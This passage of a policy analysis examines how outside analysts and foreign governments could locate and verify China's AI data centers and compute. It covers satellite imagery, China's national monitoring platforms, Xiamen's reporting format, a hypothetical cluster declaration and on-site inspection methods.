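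Chinese databases have also restricted foreign access. In April 2023 CNKI, the country's main academic database, suspended foreign institutions' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. These sources are useful because researchers sometimes name the chips they used and yearbooks record local electricity consumption. Wind, a financial data company, restricted foreign customers' access to some company information in the same period. Together with the blocks on government websites, these restrictions make it harder to match developers to their parent firms and parent firms to their buildings. Because access can end, it helps to save a copy of every useful page immediately.

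Estimates of a site's size suffer most from missing energy records. Epoch AI mentions no power permits in its summaries for the VNET campus, Horinger and Zhangbei. It bases its timelines of power and compute there on satellite images and models, plus company disclosures at Horinger. Epoch AI warns that without regulatory documents it can't see as far into a site's future, especially before construction starts. City statistics can fill some of the gap, as they do in Ulanqab, but they don't show which building uses the electricity.

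Companies in any country have reason to keep quiet about how many chips they have, because competitors would like to know. Tom's Hardware attributes the lack of detail about Chinese AI systems to state control of the companies, but that doesn't explain why private firms such as ByteDance also disclose little, or why American cloud providers refused to answer ChinaTalk.

All these restrictions affect documents and people much more than satellite images. A new 200-megawatt campus will be visible from above even if every local website is offline, but a 10-megawatt hall in a city won't be, and analysts who can't open the filing for the hall may never learn that the hall exists.

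### Whether a large site can stay hidden

Epoch AI argues that outsiders can discover very large data centers by their cooling equipment, but the land they occupy is just as conspicuous. *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares the plot for OpenAI's site in Abilene to more than 450 soccer fields, which is about 3.2 square kilometers, or 32,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. Among the sites Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025, reaching one gigawatt took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction, so satellites would pass over such a project many times before it was complete.

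*Compute at Scale*, a survey of the data center industry by Pilz and Heim (2023), gives reasons for less confidence. Public data mainly covered smaller companies and colocation, where one firm runs the building and others put their hardware in it. Colocation made up about 40 percent of data centers, so the data were thinner for the 60 percent that companies built for themselves. Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and they were only 70 percent confident in that fourfold range. They estimated that about a fifth of all data centers were in China and warned that their findings probably did not fully apply there.

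The two positions concern data centers of different sizes. In 2023 a typical new data center had a capacity of about 20 megawatts, and the average campus covered 10,000 square meters, or 100 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image. Pilz and Heim also point out that AI systems and ordinary servers occupy similar data centers, so an outsider may find a building without realizing that it holds AI systems. There is much less doubt about a site the size of Abilene.

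| IT power | H100-equivalents at 385 per megawatt | What an outsider can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 385,000 | Images should reveal the site during construction. Epoch AI is right. |
| 100 to 300 megawatts | 39,000 to 116,000 | Epoch AI is mostly right about new campuses with outdoor cooling, less so about converted halls. |
| 20 to 100 megawatts | 8,000 to 39,000 | Images can confirm a site once a document or a news report gives its address. |
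| Under 20 megawatts | Under 8,000 | Only documents are likely to reveal it. Pilz and Heim's caution is justified. |

All five Chinese sites that have been located exceed 100 megawatts, which fits this division. Its boundaries are rough and would be lower on open grassland than in a city.

A small data center can still hold a lot of compute. Pilz and Heim calculated that a 20-megawatt facility could hold about 16,000 H100s. That is half the compute Epoch AI estimates for all of Zhangbei, which has more than eight times the power but slower chips. A company with smuggled Nvidia hardware could run a significant AI system in a building that no satellite search would pick out. Such sites may be the most important ones to find for a government that enforces export controls.

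According to Tom's Hardware, a single unnamed person told Bloomberg that Z.ai had finished a gigawatt data center at an undisclosed location and switched part of it on. The same person said that Z.ai had built or operated several systems with more than 10,000 chips each. The gigawatt site will test Epoch AI's argument that large data centers are hard to hide. If it is as large as the source claimed, analysts should be able to find it by looking for recent construction on that scale, starting with the hubs. If they still can't after a year of careful searching, either the source exaggerated or large sites are easier to hide than Epoch AI thinks.

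DeepSeek's planned data center is at an earlier stage. *DeepSeek Ulanqab*, an entry in the commercial directory Data Center Map, says the data center's exact location within Ulanqab is not public. An analyst can begin collecting images of the city now and watch for cleared land. In both cases, the public learned of the project from people who knew about it before anyone identified the site in overhead images. A large data center can evidently go without a public address for months, but this doesn't show that it could stay hidden once thousands of people have worked on it.

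Beijing's wish to monitor AI companies may lead them to put more compute in data centers large enough for outsiders to find. Liu reports in *China Tightens Control Over AI Data Centers*, for The Information, that officials want companies to build in specific locations where the authorities can see more of their operations, and that companies choosing other places would wait longer for licenses. If Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu comply, more of their new capacity will go into places the state has picked, probably on large campuses. The small halls already running in Chinese cities would remain just as hard to find.

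## China's own inventory of compute and its possible use by other governments

The Chinese government is building the site list that foreign analysts lack. By August 2026 the NDA was monitoring 1,450 EFLOPS of AI compute, more than four times what Epoch AI has located at the five Chinese sites it covers. MIIT runs a second system and announced in September 2026 that this system could monitor computing across the country. Neither agency publishes data on individual sites. Another government would benefit only if Beijing shared some of the site data and outsiders could check it.

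### Two platforms and a survey

The NDA's system monitors data centers and helps assign computing jobs to them. 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) reports that more than 20 organizations that schedule such jobs have joined. The system is still officially named a "test and verification" platform. Beijing's list also has a large gap, since the system covers only about 59 percent of the NDA's own total for July.

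MIIT's system, the China Computing Power Platform, began with registration. In early 2025, companies used it to answer MIIT's survey of centers with more than 100 standard racks. The notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, dated January 6, gave companies until January 13 to respond and mentioned no penalty for missing the deadline.

MIIT has since added automatic monitoring through provincial platforms. The first ten provincial-level regions connected in August 2025, according to *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025). In September 2026 Xinhua reported that the system had expanded to all 31 regions and that national monitoring was in place. But five days later Xinhua's English service wrote that the platform was still "steadily connecting" the regions. Even a connected province may have data centers that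 send nothing to its platform.

MIIT hasn't said how often data centers report. Under a draft standard from an e-commerce association in Guangxi, *算力监控平台建设技术规范* (2026), core readings such as chip load would arrive at least once a minute. The draft cites a 2026 MIIT notice on automatic monitoring and describes data passing from a data center to a local platform and then to a higher level. It is weak evidence of national practice, and its English title, apparently left over from another document, is about clinical examinations.

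The NDA also runs a yearly survey of data resources. Under the Statistics Law, organizations that receive it must answer truthfully and on time. The survey's rules, *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), require central state-owned companies, many banks, major laboratories and larger data-service firms to state their total computing capacity. The forms have no fields for chip models, data center locations or electricity use. Companies in other industries that have built their own data centers must also respond, but their form has no question about computing capacity, so a carmaker that trains driving software on its own chips could complete it without disclosing them.

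| System | What it collects | From whom | How often | Compulsory? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDA platform | AI capacity in FP16; other details unpublished | Data centers and scheduling organizations | Unpublished | Unpublished | National totals |
| MIIT platform | Registration details and automatic readings | Centers above 100 standard racks, and provincial platforms | Unpublished | Officials ask companies to register; no published penalty | National totals and a marketplace |
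| NDA survey | Total capacity of each organization | State companies, banks, laboratories, data-service firms | Yearly | Yes | A national report |

The marketplace on MIIT's platform has more than 200 suppliers and 2,000 products. It may help an analyst find companies that rent out compute, but it is a sales catalog and doesn't show everything MIIT monitors.

Both systems will probably expand. In September the State Council, China's cabinet, called for stronger monitoring and scheduling of compute, according to Xinhua. CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, told CCTV News that the country's computing resources could now be counted and monitored.

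### What one city collects

The national agencies haven't published their reporting formats, but the city of Xiamen has. Its specification for data centers that connect to the city's platform, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), calls for far more detail than outsiders have for any Chinese site.

Each data center lists every AI chip card, along with its brand, model, speed and host server. It also names its customers and reports each one's daily compute use, split between domestic and Nvidia chips, as well as the chips' hourly utilization. An official in Xiamen could look up the chip types that Epoch AI has to infer from sales estimates. The Nvidia column also shows that at least one local government expects to record foreign chips.

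The data still have weaknesses. Xiamen asks for each card's speed without specifying a number format, and tells operators to enter the highest value if the maker gives a range. An operator could enter an 8-bit speed and double its apparent capacity, though officials could correct this from the model name. The city also defines the "usage rate" of a center's chips as the share that customers have leased. A center could report 100 percent while the leased chips sat idle, and only the hourly readings would show that they were idle.

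The daily report includes neither electricity use nor a street address. Xiamen would have to combine it with records from other offices to list sites with their power and chips. The national platforms may collect less than Xiamen does, or they may collect the missing items.

### Identifiers for public compute

Under its 2025 interconnection plan, MIIT wants each computing resource on offer to have a standard code that lists the resource's owner, industry, location, type and specifications. National, regional and industry platforms are supposed to collect these codes so that customers can search for compute anywhere in the country.

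Under *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, a plan for the offices that will run the system, a supplier registers with a service center, receives a unique code and files it with the national office. Regional and industry offices then send monitoring data on the supplier's business to the national office. MIIT had approved 17 regional offices by June 2026.

These codes would make a useful index, but they don't correspond exactly to buildings. MIIT also plans to assign them to virtual machines and programming interfaces, so one hall could have several codes, and a cloud service that runs in several halls could have just one. An analyst who treated each code as a separate site would risk counting the same hall more than once, as with duplicate entries in project documents.

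The codes also cover only "public computing resources", which the interconnection plan doesn't define. In its explanation of the plan, MIIT says the aim is to make compute from different owners searchable and available on request. The plan for the offices defines suppliers as organizations that provide computing to users. The system therefore seems to exclude military computers and companies that train their own models on their own chips. If so, the codes leave out some of the compute that matters most to a foreign government, such as chips that ByteDance or DeepSeek reserve for training.

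Even companies that sell compute may be able to choose whether to report it. In 2026 Shanghai's data bureau and communications regulator issued *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, which invited suppliers to apply to join the city's platforms. Applicants had to promise to connect their systems and report the type and scale of their compute. In return they could reach customers through the platforms, so a company with no spare chips would gain little by joining.

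### A declaration for one cluster

Suppose Beijing gave another government the following list for one of China's ten official clusters. The sites are invented, but the chips' speed and power needs match Epoch AI's estimates for real chips.

| Site | Type of building | IT power | Declared chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | New campus with outdoor cooling | 200 MW | 140,000 Ascend 910C | 106,000 |
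| B | Older halls refitted for AI | 60 MW | 75,000 Nvidia H20 | 11,000 |
| C | Hall in a city industrial park | 15 MW | 10,000 Ascend 910C | 8,000 |
| Total | | 275 MW | 225,000 | 125,000 |

The analyst can first divide each site's IT power by its number of declared chips. This gives 1,430 watts per chip at site A, 800 at site B and 1,500 at site C, all plausible for the declared chips. A careless false declaration might fail this test, but anyone with the chips' data sheets could write one that passes.

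**Location.** An address saves an analyst most of the search for a site. Satellite images could confirm sites A and B for a few hundred dollars each. Site C might look like any other industrial building, so the analyst would need an approval or an inspection record to confirm that it is a data center.

If the cooling units at site A are visible, the cooling model would probably estimate its IT power to within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If Beijing declared 200 megawatts and that figure was correct, the estimate would usually fall between 143 and 280 megawatts. Images would probably reveal a false declaration of 200 megawatts if the true figure was 400, but not if it was 250. For site B, the same margin of error gives a range of 43 to 84 megawatts, which would be wider if some of its cooling equipment is indoors.

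The analyst would depend on documents for site C. A design power figure gives an upper limit, while an estimate based only on a rack count could be too low by more than half.

Site B offers the best opportunity to cheat by misreporting chip type. If its 60 megawatts supplied H200s instead of H20s, it would have about 43,000 H100-equivalents, nearly four times the declared figure. The power figure would still be correct, and the building would look the same from above. The hidden 32,000 H100-equivalents would equal a quarter of the whole cluster's declared compute.

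A tender or a company filing might reveal the H200s. National supply data almost certainly wouldn't, because a discrepancy of 32,000 is smaller than the uncertainty about smuggling. The declared 910Cs would also be consistent with the supply data, since 150,000 is only about 17 percent of what Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Supply data would be more useful for checking a declaration that covered the whole country, because Beijing couldn't then attribute more Huawei chips to its sites than Huawei had made.

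An outside analyst can estimate the number of chips only by dividing the site's estimated power by the power each chip needs. Even if the analyst has correctly identified the chip type at site A, the estimate could be anywhere from 100,000 to 196,000 chips.

Beijing would also be declaring, at least implicitly, that the cluster has no AI sites beyond those it listed. Satellite images could test this for new campuses above 100 megawatts but would be little help with small halls. Leaving out one 20-megawatt hall with 16,000 H100s would understate the cluster's compute by about 11 percent.

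### What a visit would add

Inspectors could measure electricity much more accurately than satellites can. A billing meter is typically accurate to about 1 percent, but its reading includes the power used for cooling. If the meter at site A showed 240 megawatts and the PUE were between 1.2 and 1.4, IT power would be between 171 and 200 megawatts. Meters on the circuits that supply the racks would remove this uncertainty. Inspectors would also need to know how busy the chips were, since a half-idle hall draws much less than its capacity.

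They wouldn't have to open every rack to check the chips. If site A uses Huawei's 384-chip systems, its 140,000 chips fill about 5,800 racks. The chance of missing a false declaration depends on how many racks the inspectors open:

Chance of missing every wrong rack = (1 − share of racks that are wrong)^(number of racks opened)

If one rack in ten held undeclared chips, inspectors who opened 29 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such rack. If only one in a hundred did, they would need to open about 300 for the same chance. They would have to choose from the racks they saw in the hall. If they chose chips from an official list, they could confirm that the listed chips were there but would miss any that officials had left out.

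At site B, the inspectors could also time a standard calculation, which an H200 should finish almost seven times as fast as an H20. A fast result would prove that the chip was not an H20. But the operator could have limited a faster chip's speed in software, so the inspectors would also need to examine the hardware.

| Entry | Best check from outside | Error without a visit | What a visit could do |
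|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Images for A and B, documents for C | Very small for A and B | Confirm that C is a data center |
| Power | Cooling units for A and B, documents for C | Factor of 1.4 for A, possibly more for B and C | Measure it to within about 1 percent |
| Chip type | Tenders, filings and supply data | Nearly fourfold for B's compute | Identify chips in a random sample of racks |
| Number of chips | Power divided by watts per chip | At least as large as the power error | Count racks and the chips in a sample |
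| No other sites | Images for large campuses, documents for small halls | Unknown, and worst below 20 megawatts | Nothing, unless inspectors can visit undeclared places |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix, because inspectors could visit the three declared sites, confirm every number on the list, and still miss an undeclared fourth site across the street.

### What central control makes easier

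A government that already monitors its data centers can produce a declaration cheaply. If other cities collect what Xiamen does, much of the work would be combining databases and adding addresses and electricity use. The receiving government would save money too, because it could buy images of the declared sites rather than of whole hubs.

A foreign government could also check past records by choosing a date at random, asking for that day's readings and comparing them with an archived satellite image. If the readings showed a building at full load while snow lay in the fans of its chillers, as it did at Zhangbei, Beijing would have to explain the contradiction. Officials who falsified the records would have to make them consistent with images they might never have seen.

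The United States has no national inventory of compute and would have to collect the information from private companies. But no single American office could remove a site from every company's records.

Beijing could understate its compute without inventing any numbers, because the authority that makes the list can also decide what belongs on it. It could declare only monitored capacity, only public resources or only centers above 100 standard racks, or use whichever agency's count was lower. Under the NDA survey's instructions, defense companies with secret names are to report under their public ones, so a site could appear on a list without revealing whom it serves.

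Digital signatures wouldn't solve the problem. In Xiamen, each data center signs its reports with a secret key the platform issued. The platform needs the same key to check the signature, so its staff could forge a report from the data center. The system protects Xiamen from tampering by outsiders, but it can't assure a foreign government that Xiamen didn't forge the reports itself.

The NDA, MIIT, energy inspectors and power companies all hold records on some of the same sites, which provides a partial safeguard against concealment. In 2025 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization inspected data centers' energy use through both written and on-site checks. To hide an inspected site convincingly, Beijing would have to remove it from several sets of records. A foreign government could request two sets and compare them. But all these bodies answer to the same leadership,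 which could reconcile the records before handing them over, so the comparison would be better at catching mistakes than planned deception.

A declaration would therefore be most useful for large campuses, where outsiders can check at least the buildings and the approximate power. Outsiders now know the least about small halls, and declared information about those halls would also be the least trustworthy.

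### What specialists have proposed

FAS recommends satellite images as one of several ways to verify future international agreements on AI. But its study focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in ordinary city buildings. Its approach would suit site A and possibly site B, but site C would need other methods.

The US government could, without China's consent, adopt ChinaTalk's proposal to require American cloud companies to identify their customers, but that requirement would add nothing to a list of sites inside China.

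Chinese specialists and officials discuss the inventory mainly as a tool for domestic policy. He Baohong told Xinhua that the government was now concerned not only with building data centers but also with whether it can monitor and schedule them and whether businesses use them. MIIT's interconnection plan calls for international cooperation on computing, in the form of promoting China's approach to interconnection and helping to set international standards. If other countries adopted the same codes, their lists would be easier to compare, but China would not have to share its own.

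China has made no public offer to share site-level compute data with other governments or to let foreign inspectors check them.

Beijing has practical reasons not to share its inventory. A list like Xiamen's, with every Nvidia chip and every customer, would help American officials enforce export controls. Beijing would also gain less than Washington from an exchange, because the largest American sites are already much better documented than the Chinese ones. The Statistics Law prohibits officials from giving outsiders survey data that identify a respondent, or from using such data for anything except statistics, so the NDA could not just hand over its survey forms. The government could collect the same information under other rules if it wanted an agreement.

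Publishing totals for each of the ten clusters would be a smaller step. It would not expose individual companies in clusters with many operators, and the agencies probably have most of the data needed. Analysts could then compare each total with the sites they had found, as they already can for Hohhot, and see which clusters contain the most compute they had missed. They would still have to find the buildings.
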